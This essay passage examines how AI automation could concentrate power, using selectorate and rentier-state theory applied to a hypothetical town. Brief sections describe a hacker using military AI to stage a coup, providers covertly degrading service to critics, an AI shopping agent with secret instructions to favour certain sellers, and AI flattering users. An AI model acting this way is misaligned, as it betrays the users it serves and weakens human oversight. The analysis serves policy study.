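Reducing W from a small number to zero could be dangerous for the controller. Ten supporters are cheap because they expect the leader to keep paying them for years. If they see that machines will soon replace them, they will value that future pay much less. Suppose they think there is an even chance each year that the whole coalition will become unnecessary, whoever is in charge. The effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the pay needed to keep each of them loyal rises from about 10 credits to about 55. A challenger who offered a large sum immediately would then be much more tempting.

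The last essential people would also try to stay essential. An engineer might leave part of a procedure unwritten, or insist on a physical key that only she can turn, and the controller would have strong reason to find out. This struggle is inferred from the model, which itself treats W as fixed by a country's institutions. The inference suggests that a controller might be least secure shortly before automation made human support unnecessary.

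### Who could still remove the controller

The argument that W will fall to zero assumes that eventually no human will be able to remove the controller. People who maintain the AI, could tamper with it, or have legal authority over it might keep that ability even if machines did nearly all the work.

People who maintain the system have power only if they are hard to replace. A technician in Kelby who repairs the cooling pumps could shut the system down, but the controller could replace that technician with another, and a robot might soon do the repairs. A foreign company that makes the only suitable chips would be in a stronger position, because the controller would have to keep it satisfied for as long as chips wore out and nobody else could make replacements.

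Someone who can tamper with the system may not need a coalition. In the 2002 model, a challenger has to win over at least W people, but Hadshar points out that an actor with a strong advantage in hacking might disable many military AI systems at once or use them to stage a coup. One skilled person inside the company could then be more dangerous than many unhappy residents. A controller might pay such a person well, watch her closely, or both, because of the harm she could do, even if the controller didn't need her help.

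Legal authority is harder to assess because it depends on whom the machines obey. If Kelby's board dismisses the chief executive and the system keeps following the chief executive's orders, the directors were never essential. If the system follows the board's decision, the directors are essential even though they do no other work. The same is true of voters. An automated police force that reliably enforced election results would keep W as large as the election rules made it. Automation would remove people's power to refuse to work, but not necessarily their power to choose who gives the orders.

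The argument therefore depends heavily on how the AI is designed. Anyone who can retrain the system also has a great deal of power, since a rule protects nobody if the controller can delete it. If changing the system's loyalties required several independent people to agree, each of them would have bargaining power.

The people who keep a controller in power may also live somewhere else. Hadshar observes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one government might still be far from controlling everything. Kelby's controller could depend on a national parliament, a foreign investor and a chip supplier, all outside the town. W would then be well above zero, even though none of the essential supporters would be residents.

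### How well the theory fits real governments

All of this assumes that the size of the winning coalition, W, matters as much as the theory implies. The evidence for that is weaker than the 2003 book suggested, partly because W is hard to measure. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that the book gave each country one point for a non-military regime, one if the chief executive did not inherit the job or win it in a rigged, unopposed election, one for open recruitment of the chief executive, and one for competitive parties. It then divided the total by four to get a score between 0 and 1. The score is a rough guide to how many supporters a leader needs, and it closely resembles a measure of democracy.

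Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that *The Logic of Political Survival* had not separated the effect of W from that of democracy. Countries with a large W also tend to be democratic, so a fair test has to compare countries that are equally democratic. The book's analysis was meant to do this, but it controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S could not predict. Everything that W and democracy had in common therefore counted as an effect of W. Clarke and Stone showed that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out.

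When Clarke and Stone corrected the method, 33 of the 70 results they checked no longer supported the theory. In 28 of these, coalition size no longer had a statistically significant effect, and in the other five the effect was significant but reversed. For example, the book had reported that government spending was higher under leaders with larger coalitions, but the corrected results showed it was lower. Some of the effects that survived were much smaller. The book credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large.

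The theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy. They reported that W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and that for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than other aspects of democracy did. These results were much more favourable to the theory than Clarke and Stone's corrected ones. In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) remained sceptical because the new tests did not solve the problem of measuring W and S.

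Gallagher and Hanson also object to how the theory treats dictatorships. It predicts that Communist countries should resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite represses people and does little for their welfare. China and Vietnam also have narrow elites, but they have combined repression with rapid growth and large reductions in poverty. The model cannot easily produce this combination because it puts schools, clinics and roads in the same category as free speech and freedom of assembly, so a leader who provides less of one must provide less of the other. In a later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), they point out that many autocracies have no formal institutions for deciding who takes over, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

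Kelby could easily be another exception. AI might make medicine and teaching very cheap to provide to everyone, even if the controller banned public meetings. In the earlier example, a public good worth $20 per person was the better choice for a coalition of more than 50. If AI made the same spending worth $200 per person, it would be the better choice for any coalition of more than five. A handful of engineers might then prefer an excellent town clinic to bonuses, and the electrician would benefit despite having no influence over the decision. A small W might not make her poor, though it would still be bad for her political freedom.

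A large W does not guarantee that she would benefit either. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the prediction about public goods depends on peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions don't justify. In their simpler models, leaders with large coalitions may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit a group and exclude outsiders. A Kelby controller who needed 500 supporters might build a superb clinic that only those 500 could use.

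The theory does somewhat better at explaining how long leaders last. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a small-coalition leader's risk of removal after five years was less than a sixth of what it was in the first month, while the risk for large-coalition leaders had hardly fallen. This fits the idea that supporters become loyal once they know the leader has chosen to keep them, although *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions the book's claims about survival because of the same measurement problems. All these leaders also depended on human soldiers and officials, so the results can't show what would happen if a leader needed almost no supporters.

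If a few people did remain essential, it would matter who they were. Gallagher and Hanson argue that the composition of a ruling coalition is at least as important as its size, since members of a small coalition may want development as well as private rewards. Ten essential engineers raising children in Kelby would probably insist on a good school, while ten working remotely from another country might ask for cash.

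## The view that people are paid to stay quiet, or neglected

Ten engineers can bargain with Kelby's controller because it needs them, but the retired electrician has nothing to bargain with. With 40,000 people competing for forty houses on the hill, she may well decide that trying to win over the housing officer isn't worth her time. Rentier theory predicts that the controller will pay people like her and that they will stay out of politics in return. Several writers on AI instead expect the controller to neglect them, because it will no longer benefit from keeping them healthy, educated or content.

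### How oil money keeps people quiet

Very few people produce a rentier state's wealth. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) reported that no more than 3% of workers in the Arab oil states of the time produced and distributed the oil wealth, which made up 60 to 80% of measured GDP. Everyone else helped to hand out the money or spend it.

Beblawi insisted that the rent must come from abroad, because productive people at home have to pay any domestic rent. With AI, a provider's income might come entirely from inside the country without a class of workers to produce it, so Kelby could behave like an oil state even if it sold nothing abroad.

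A government that lives on taxes has to find out what people earn and collect part of it, which Kulveit and colleagues point out relies on widespread voluntary compliance. People who pay want to know where the money went, and they can make trouble if they dislike the answer. Beblawi thought citizens who pay virtually no tax demand much less say in government. If Kelby's controller wastes half its income, the electrician loses nothing she earned, and she may never hear about it.

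Public spending also gives people something to lose. Beblawi writes that in the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait wanted notable families to have a stake in the new state, so his government bought their land at prices that had little to do with its market value. Ordinary citizens of the oil states could reasonably hope for a government job, and many who had one saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Citizenship itself became a kind of asset when Kuwait's government reserved shares in new companies for every citizen, and people who didn't want theirs sold the right to buy them, with citizenship certificates as proof.

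Groups that might have organised opposition grew dependent too. The law in the oil states required foreign companies to sell through local agents, and some of the great trading families made their fortunes from these agencies. A merchant whose car dealership depended on this law had good reason to stay on good terms with whoever could change it.

Governments can also spend rent on force. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) distinguishes the "rentier effect" of low taxes and patronage from a "repression effect", in which governments use the money to build up their security forces, and a "modernization effect", in which growth based on oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy. He found at least limited support for all three. Gray, a specialist on the Gulf, describes the theory in much the same terms and calls it simplistic.

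People still sought favors from rulers in states that paid their citizens. Beblawi describes states with free or very cheap schools and clinics where the ruling elite received commission fees, brokers arranged contracts, and businessmen lobbied royal families. Similarly, the electrician might take her credit and stay at home while richer residents compete for the contract to run the ferry.

### Why institutions came to need people

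The case for neglect starts from the reasons governments and firms have had to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues divide these into explicit and implicit influence. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions can't run without them. For example, a state that needs engineers builds schools, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may be the more important of the two, although it is hard to notice because every society so far has had it.

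History gives this view some support. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel finds that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when rulers needed large numbers of willing soldiers. Later, employers needed educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to people who would otherwise have resented paying for it. He doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause, partly because democracy correlates only weakly with how heavily armed a population is. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, gives that fear more weight. Their disagreement matters less for AI, which could replace workers and soldiers and also make revolts easier to stop.

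In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) fear that AI will concentrate power and wealth as bronze did. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine argue that AI takes immense capital to build, that a few organisations will probably control it, and that those who earn rents from it won't need other people for revenue.

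Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out and producing it still takes workers. A common reply is that some jobs will survive because people want a human to do them. Most parents would rather have a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine answer that parents' wishes won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school.

Government accounts could show whether this is happening. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, according to The Intelligence Curse, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies approached oil's share in these countries, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could earn a living. But Norway and Saudi Arabia treat their citizens very differently, so the share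 alone isn't enough to predict what a government will do.

Some versions of the argument get the oil states wrong. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers with oil revenue have sometimes spent it generously on their citizens, as in Oman, where it funded a rapid growth in public services.

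### Rich but unimportant, or simply poor

Neglected people could stay comfortable for a long time. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, labour's share of the economy falls towards zero, but people still receive money from investments or the state. Suppose Kelby's economy produces 1 million credits a year and the residents get 400,000. Twenty years later it produces 100 million and they get 800,000. The residents live twice as well, but their share has fallen from 40% to 0.8%, and the farms, builders and shipyards now sell nearly all their output to someone else.

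Politics could change in a similar way. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Crime might fall and services might improve, but a resident who disliked a decision would find it hard to learn who had made it.

Absolute disempowerment could begin with the price of land, energy and raw materials, which AI systems would also need. Suppose the electrician's share of the 800,000 is 20 credits a year, of which she spends 5 on the land and energy behind her flat and her food, and 15 on everything else. AI cuts the cost of everything else to 1 credit, but demand from data centres raises land and energy prices sixfold. The same life now costs her 31 credits, so she can't pay for heating, even though she can still watch any film she likes. In the political version, the state comes to treat people as a nuisance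 or a threat and runs itself for its own survival.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how the rich might stop doing business with everyone else. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and clothes and to hire cooks and gardeners. It pays tax at almost every step. If robots were good enough, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow food and cotton on the family's own land. The family would then have no customers or employees, and hardly any transactions for a government to tax.

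Carvalho argues that this would be worse than feudalism, because a lord needed peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom bound him to them, whereas an owner with robots could leave. He concludes that the elite would have no incentive to support a basic income, and that many public goods could become private ones for a small circle. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for. The scenario assumes that families would give up the variety of a world market and live on what their own robots can make, which even very rich people may not want to do.

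### When a controller would pay

A controller with its own income might pay people or ignore them. Starting from the case of Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that oil rulers turn to mass welfare when subversive movements threaten the whole system. Without such a threat, they expect a small group to keep the oil money. Payment is then insurance, which a ruler buys if it costs less than the harm it prevents.

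The comparison is easy to write down. Let C be the yearly cost of keeping the residents comfortable, and V the amount the controller would gladly spend on them for their own sake. If it neglects them, it pays G for guards and faces a yearly chance q of losing its position, which is worth L. It does better to pay when

C − V < G + qL.

Suppose Kelby's controller has an income of 1 million credits a year and values its position at 10 million. Keeping residents comfortable costs 10 credits each, or 400,000 in all, and comfortable residents never revolt. If the controller neglects them and relies on its existing police, it has a 5% chance of being overthrown each year. AI guards would cost 50,000 credits and cut that chance to 1%. Better AI guards would cost 10,000 and cut it to zero.

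| Situation | Net cost of paying | Cost of neglect | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing police | 400,000 | 500,000 | Pay |
| AI guards | 400,000 | 150,000 | Neglect |
| AI guards, and goods ten times cheaper | 40,000 | 150,000 | Pay |
| Better guards, and goods ten times cheaper | 40,000 | 10,000 | Neglect |
| The same, with a controller who would gladly spend 35,000 on residents | 5,000 | 10,000 | Pay |

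The answer changes with every row, so confident predictions of either outcome seem premature. AI would lower the cost of both looking after people and controlling them, and the outcome depends partly on which cost falls further. Once control costs almost nothing, the threat of revolt no longer matters and the outcome depends on the controller's values. The controller doesn't have to be exceptionally generous. In the last two rows, it pays if it would willingly give up more than 30,000 credits, which is 3% of its income.

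The model leaves out small payments, which may be worse than none. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) shows that giving away large shares of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away small shares can trigger it. It also finds that paying people directly prevents conflict better than sending the money to local governments. A controller who halved everyone's payment to save 200,000 credits might still face a revolt.

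Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt will protect people for long, because a regime that pays people out of fear can stop once it feels safe. They expect AI to let states spot nearly every serious threat early, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. Von Knebel agrees that surveillance will probably get cheaper, but notes predictions that autonomous weapons will also spread to people outside governments. That would keep rulers afraid of revolt, but it would also create other serious dangers.

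He also sees a reason to provide for people who pose no threat. An autocracy that provided basic services, as the Gulf states do, would have some of the popular support that has helped democracies. Von Knebel suspects that such regimes could be the most stable autocracies. If he is right, a Kelby with excellent clinics and no elections might last longer than one that left people to grow their own food.

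### How the provider could capture the state

All of this assumes that whoever wants to pay has the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which income moves from workers to the owners of AI, who may be abroad, and examines which taxes could still reach it. Carvalho explains that an AI company can hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its own subsidiaries to use it, so very little profit appears in the countries where it does business. Their governments would lose income tax from displaced workers and collect little from the company that displaced them.

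Even the provider's home government would be in a weak position. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as demand for welfare rises, so the government would have to make a deal with the AI companies to shift taxes onto them. In return, the companies would gain considerable power over what the government funds. If the provider supplied nine-tenths of Kelby's public budget, a mayor who wanted to inspect its safety records would have to consider the risk of losing funding for next year's clinic.

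Companies could also influence politics in more familiar ways. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, worries that AI's owners will use donations, lobbying and personal connections to drown out the majority, and will push for laws that keep out competitors. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% by 2012. This shows that rich donors can come to dominate campaign finance, but because it happened without AI, it doesn't show how much policy they could buy in an AI economy.

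Beblawi observed that the few who control a large rent can use it to take political power, or else politicians will be tempted to take the rent from them. An AI company might likewise take over the government, or be taken over by it. Carvalho predicts something closer to a merger. He thinks competition with China will lead the US government to finance the leading AI companies, shield them from some competition and guard their models, until it becomes hard to tell the companies from the state. A merger could be worse for the residents than either kind of takeover, because they could no longer ask the government to restrain the company.

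A provider could discipline outsiders by cutting them off. Carvalho argues that since AI would do much of a country's thinking work, leading companies could cause something like a national strike by withdrawing it. They could also refuse service to a business they disliked, or quietly give it worse AI agents, which would be very hard to prove.

Companies that had rebuilt themselves around AI would be especially exposed. If a shipyard in the next town replaced staff who cost 100 credits a year with AI that costs 20, then once the staff had gone, the provider could raise its price to nearly 100 before the yard would consider hiring people again. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It would first hurt the yard's owners, who are rich by Kelby's standards, so the victims of neglect and of exclusion might not be the same people.

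### Could competitors take the rent away?

Unlike an oil field, which belongs to whoever holds the land, an AI model is fairly easy to imitate. Carvalho takes this seriously, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released its R1 model in January 2025 and showed that a cheaper system could match the leading American ones of the time. If anyone could run highly capable AI at low cost, a company's threat to withdraw its own would matter little, and every country could have its own system.

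He gives several reasons the rent might last. Advanced uses may need enormous computing power even if training becomes cheap. Governments may restrict powerful models on security grounds, which would protect the companies already licensed to run them. Profits could also move to businesses that build products on the models, much as Google and Amazon earned more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment.

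Competition would weaken the argument about rents much more than the argument about neglect. If ten companies sell AI at cost, nobody collects a large rent, but the electrician still needs money to buy anything. Competition might even make it harder to pay her, because there would be less profit for a government to tax. The outlook is better if people own some of the machines. Boix thinks AI could make automated production so cheap that almost anyone could set up a workshop, which would give people a real outside option, but he thinks AI could equally concentrate ownership.

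### If looking after people costs almost nothing

A very rich controller could support everyone with a small fraction of its wealth. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) argues that, across the whole economy, AI raises total output, so some redistribution could leave every kind of worker better off. The money would therefore exist, but someone would still have to choose to hand it over, which takes less generosity as the controller gets richer.

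Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition have no natural stopping point. A state that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that let them reinvest everything. How far behind depends on how much of its income goes to support. Suppose a controller's income grows by 20% a year if it reinvests all of it, and proportionally less if it reinvests less. If it always gives 40% of its income to its residents, its income grows by 12% a year, and after thirty years a rival that started with the same income and gave nothing has nearly eight times as much. If support takes only 4%, the rival ends up with 22% more. A lead of that size might decide a war between near equals, but it would be a poor reason to let 40,000 people go hungry.

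The cost of support would probably keep falling as a share of income, which narrows the gap further. The main exception is the one shown by the electrician's heating bill. If AI systems and people compete for the same land and energy, the cost of keeping people alive rises along with the economy, and indifference becomes more dangerous. So as long as land and energy stay cheap, the objection is a strong reason to doubt that people will starve. It is much less reassuring about their political position, since a controller that spends so little to support them can ignore their opinions just as easily.

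### Governments that have to win elections

Elected governments spend heavily on people who bring in little revenue, such as pensioners, because those people vote. Boix is relatively optimistic for this reason. He argues that when a new technology hurts many voters, politicians who want to keep their jobs have to respond with retraining, benefits or regulation, and if the response works, people go on accepting the system. He calls this re-equilibration, and he doesn't expect it in authoritarian states, especially if AI leaves the ruling class unharmed.

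He considers two degrees of automation. In "quasi-automation", which he thought more probable in 2021, highly skilled people keep their jobs and everyone else struggles. Under full automation, nobody works and the only divide is between those who own capital and those who don't. Even quasi-automation would strain the twentieth-century arrangement in which businesses accepted taxes for schools and hospitals partly because they needed healthy, educated staff. An AI company with few employees might oppose that spending, while voters without good jobs would ask for money instead of training.

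In Boix's data, 69 democracies collapsed between 1800 and 2007. Half had incomes below $2,500 per person, and none had an income above $10,000. But every rich democracy in that period also relied on its citizens' work. If the citizens' usefulness protected them and high income merely came with it, the record is much less reassuring about Kelby.

Von Knebel is gloomier, partly because he thinks AI wealth may be hard to move. On the theory he and Boix share, rich people are more willing to accept democracy when they can take their money elsewhere, since that limits how much a majority can tax them. Boix expects digital know-how to be usable anywhere, but von Knebel worries that data and computing hardware may resemble oil wells, which owners can't move, giving them more reason to fear voters. Owners who can move their wealth may accept elections, but a government can't raise much money from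 them to support everyone else.

Norway shows that voters can control a large rent, but as *The Intelligence Curse* stresses, it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI use before they lose their reasons to look after people. Its argument about timing is sound even if its description of Oman is wrong. A Kelby council that still got most of its money from residents could vote for such a tax this year, but once the provider supplied most of its budget, the council would probably need the provider's permission.

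## The view that rules, rival providers and personal AI keep people independent

Some people accept that one AI provider might supply nearly all of a town's goods, but doubt that the town would then have to court or obey whoever controls the provider. They think life with AI could be like living on a pension for everyone. Most pensioners no longer work for their income, yet few have to flatter anyone to get it. The law sets the amount, the clerk who sends it can't decide who deserves it, and a pensioner who campaigns against the government still receives the same payment.

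Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, defends part of this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that people own the machines, so if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to human owners, whose own AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson guesses that if AI reliably pursues the goals people give it, every human losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

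None of this helps the retired electrician in Kelby, who owns no machines. Davidson himself expects economic power to become much more concentrated, and argues only that some humans will keep it. To stay independent, the electrician would need an income, a supplier or a legal right that the controller couldn't easily take away.

### An income that nobody can refuse

If a general rule gives every resident the same credit, nobody gains by courting the housing officer for it, as in Tullock's contest when a fixed formula paid out the whole grant. This protection is limited because somebody can usually change the rule.

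To make that harder, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, and that the law require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. Suppose Kelby's council pays each resident 5 credits a year. To punish the harbour district for how it voted, the council only has to leave the district out of the next budget. If residents instead own shares worth 100 credits that return 5%, the council has to confiscate those shares, and the owners can fight it in court.

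But residents who spend all their returns own a shrinking share of a growing economy. Suppose the shares return 10% a year and the economy grows at the same rate. After thirty years, a resident who has spent every return still owns 100 credits' worth of shares and earns the same income, but the economy is more than seventeen times larger, so her share of it has fallen by 94%. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a remedy called universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, so that payments rise with the total stock of capital. They add that the policy would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate these holdings.

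In the discussion under Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit objected that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on investments would depend on the state more. Davidson asked why, since the whole system already depends on the state. Another participant answered that someone who loses her savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right. Shares would protect the electrician from a spiteful council, but she would need honest courts even more than she does now.

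The same participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were getting closer to stock market listings in October 2026. Listings may give people a legal way to invest in those two companies, but she would still need money to buy the shares.

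### Rival suppliers, and who owns the machines

Drago and Laine argue that computers would have kept strengthening large companies and bureaucracies if personal computers had never taken off. They want AI to spread much as personal computers did, through open-weight models, easy tools for adapting a model to one person's knowledge, and eventually a powerful AI chip in every home. Price also matters, because a company can afford an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year, but the employee it replaces may not be able to.

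Rivals are much less useful to customers if they agree not to compete. A standard model of price-fixing shows when such an agreement would last. Suppose n providers can together earn P credits a year by charging what a monopolist would, and they split it equally. A provider that undercuts the others takes the whole P for one year, after which they all compete and the profit disappears. If δ again stands for what next year's credit is worth now, each provider does better to keep the agreement when

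P/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ P, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With δ at 0.9, as many as ten providers could keep prices high. If they could spot a price cut within a month, more than a hundred could, because cheating would be profitable for only a month. The model leaves out competition law and new entrants, either of which could break the agreement. But AI that watched rivals' prices would make cheating easier to spot. Davidson thinks AI companies could coordinate to avoid a disaster, partly because there are few big ones and AI will help them reach agreements, but the same conditions would also help them coordinate against their customers.

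Growiec and colleagues think AI tends towards natural monopoly, because training a leading model is very expensive and the finished software can spread almost instantly to all available hardware. They suspect AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow quickly.

An open-weight model offers some protection, since its maker can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. But it still needs machines. In Growiec and colleagues' model, production requires physical capital, such as chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions, they become plentiful and machines scarce. The share of income going to machine owners then rises towards 100%, while the share paid for AI software falls towards zero. The electrician might have a free model that can explain how to grow tomatoes, but lack the greenhouse and robot needed to grow them.

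Wider access to powerful AI would also help people who want to misuse it. Drago and Laine worry that a catastrophe would lead governments to centralise control, so they want open models to be accompanied by defences such as screening synthetic DNA orders and using AI to rewrite insecure software.

### A personal AI on the resident's side

Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI "that actively represents their political interests" could solve many problems of oversight. At present, a resident who suspects the housing officer of favouring friends has to read years of decisions, find other disappointed applicants and persuade them to share the cost of a lawyer. Her AI could read the decisions overnight, contact the other applicants' AIs and draft an agreement to sue together. Drago and Laine also imagine a platform that shows which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they probably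 wanted.

Such an adviser would make existing rights much easier to use, but it wouldn't create new ones. Even with thorough evidence against the housing officer, the residents couldn't use it if no court would hear their case.

The adviser also has to be loyal. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that an AI can't be a user's trusted agent while it maximises a platform's profit, and that a more capable model would only be better at making money from the user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty in agency law. In Kelby, a disloyal adviser might gently talk residents out of appealing against the provider's decisions.

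*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that developers owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, because users come to rely on systems that developers still control. It cites work by Lange on how a provider can wrong users by changing an AI companion without their agreement. An update could likewise make an AI adviser less loyal to its user. A legal duty would help only if somebody independent could inspect the update and punish the provider.

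Owning the adviser would remove the provider's conflict of interest, but the adviser might still do its job badly. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents dealing with a platform whose aims differed from their user's. The platform's requests for data and the user's own rules about consent caused more trouble than the platform's ranking of options. A simple rule-based agent did better than the models, and giving the models a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap. The users were fictional and the test didn't cover politics, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model people run themselves will protect them.

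Davidson worries that companies might stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad, or because customers prefer flattery. He doubts this would go very far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and its honesty there might carry over to other subjects. A participant in the discussion was less hopeful and asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now.

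AI could also change what people want. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though the people running them have almost no money. Davidson replies that people who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do badly, so others will copy people who are flourishing. This may protect people from an addiction that ruins someone's life within a year, but it would work less well against the belief that the provider always knows best, which might do a person no obvious harm until she needed to object.

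### Turning unwritten checks into law

Some of the most important checks on governments aren't written in any constitution, such as soldiers' ability to refuse to join a coup. An army of obedient machines would remove this check, so optimists want explicit checks to replace it. For example, military AI could refuse unlawful orders, or act only when several independent offices agreed. Optimists argue that AI makes it easier to build both an army that answers to one person and one that follows the law.

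Supporters of this view also point out that many powerful people already depend on legal rights they could not enforce themselves. A factory owner has a legal title and expects the police to defend it, but could not hold the factory against its workers by force. If power always went to whoever had the most physical strength, shareholders would have lost their property long ago. Critics reply that owners, workers and the state still need one another, so all of them would lose something by breaking the arrangement. Workers who rebel risk their lives and have to organise thousands of others, whereas an elite with machines that obey it would have neither problem.

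The critics' reply is a strong reason to write rules constraining the army before automating it. A government might automate the army under a trustworthy leader and later hand it to someone worse. Writing the rules would also be easier than checking that the machines obey them, because AI is much harder to inspect than a tank.

Kulveit doubts that formal power would continue to give people real control. He notes that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king now has little say over them. Another participant objected that kings did not give up power without a fight. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne to a successor who accepted much tighter limits. On this account, people with formal power would notice a threat and resist it. But the kings resisted and still lost to opponents with more force, so voters who have only their formal rights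 have little reason to expect that resistance would work.

Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials who saw themselves losing control wouldn't change the AI's goals. Whether they could would depend on who was allowed to change them. Requiring the courts, the legislature and the executive to agree would make a dictatorship harder to establish, but it would also make a badly chosen goal harder to correct.

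### Acting while people still have leverage

Davidson thinks society can respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens, because people will understand the problem better by then and will have AI to help. Drago and Laine are less confident. They expect governments to have less reason to care about people while legislators are still working on a solution, so they want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because a government leader with AI could otherwise act before anyone had time to object.

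American politicians have at least started proposing a public stake in AI companies while most voters still have jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that certain AI companies give half their equity to a public fund. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, the public would receive direct payments as its value grew, and the government would gain voting rights and board seats at the companies. Congress's research service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Tilo's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (2026) reports that most Americans polled supported the proposal.

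OpenAI made its own proposal for a public wealth fund in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that a government with a large stake in these companies would have reason to keep them from failing. Voters could have the same conflict of interest. If Kelby's residents lived on the provider's dividends, a cheaper rival would cut their income, and they might vote to keep it out.

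### What each proposal would change

In 2024, TechSpot reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that instead of cash, everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate. If the provider ran the computers, that share would be another credit it could cancel. If residents held the chips themselves, they would have an outside option, and the controller might have to buy computing power from them.

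Taxes on AI use would pay for other protections. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a percentage charge on tokens, the small units of text that models process. The customer's government would collect it, even if the provider was abroad. Growiec and colleagues think such a tax would reduce inequality at first but raise very little once the income went to owners of machines. They also discuss having governments auction permits to build chips and robots and share the proceeds. Companies would find this harder to evade because they would have to pay before building anything.

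A duty to serve every customer on equal terms, like that of many railways and telephone companies in the past and present, would directly limit a provider's discretion. The duty might be hard to enforce if the provider could quietly give its critics worse service.

| Proposal | Less discretion? | Outside option? | Something the controller needs? | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Yes, if a general rule sets it | Only if rivals will take the money | No | A later government can cut it |
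| Shares in AI capital | Yes, and harder to reverse | Partly, if people own shares in several firms | Votes, if the shares carry them | Confiscation, and owners who profit from monopoly |
| Computing power | Yes, if everyone gets the same amount | Yes, if people hold the machines | Yes, while computing power is scarce | The provider may run the machines |
| Tax on AI use | No | No | No | Revenue shrinks, and firms can avoid it |
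| Open-weight models | Partly, since nobody can recall them | Yes, for people with hardware | No | Machines stay scarce, and newer models may be closed |
| Duty to serve all equally | Yes | No | No | Hidden differences in service |

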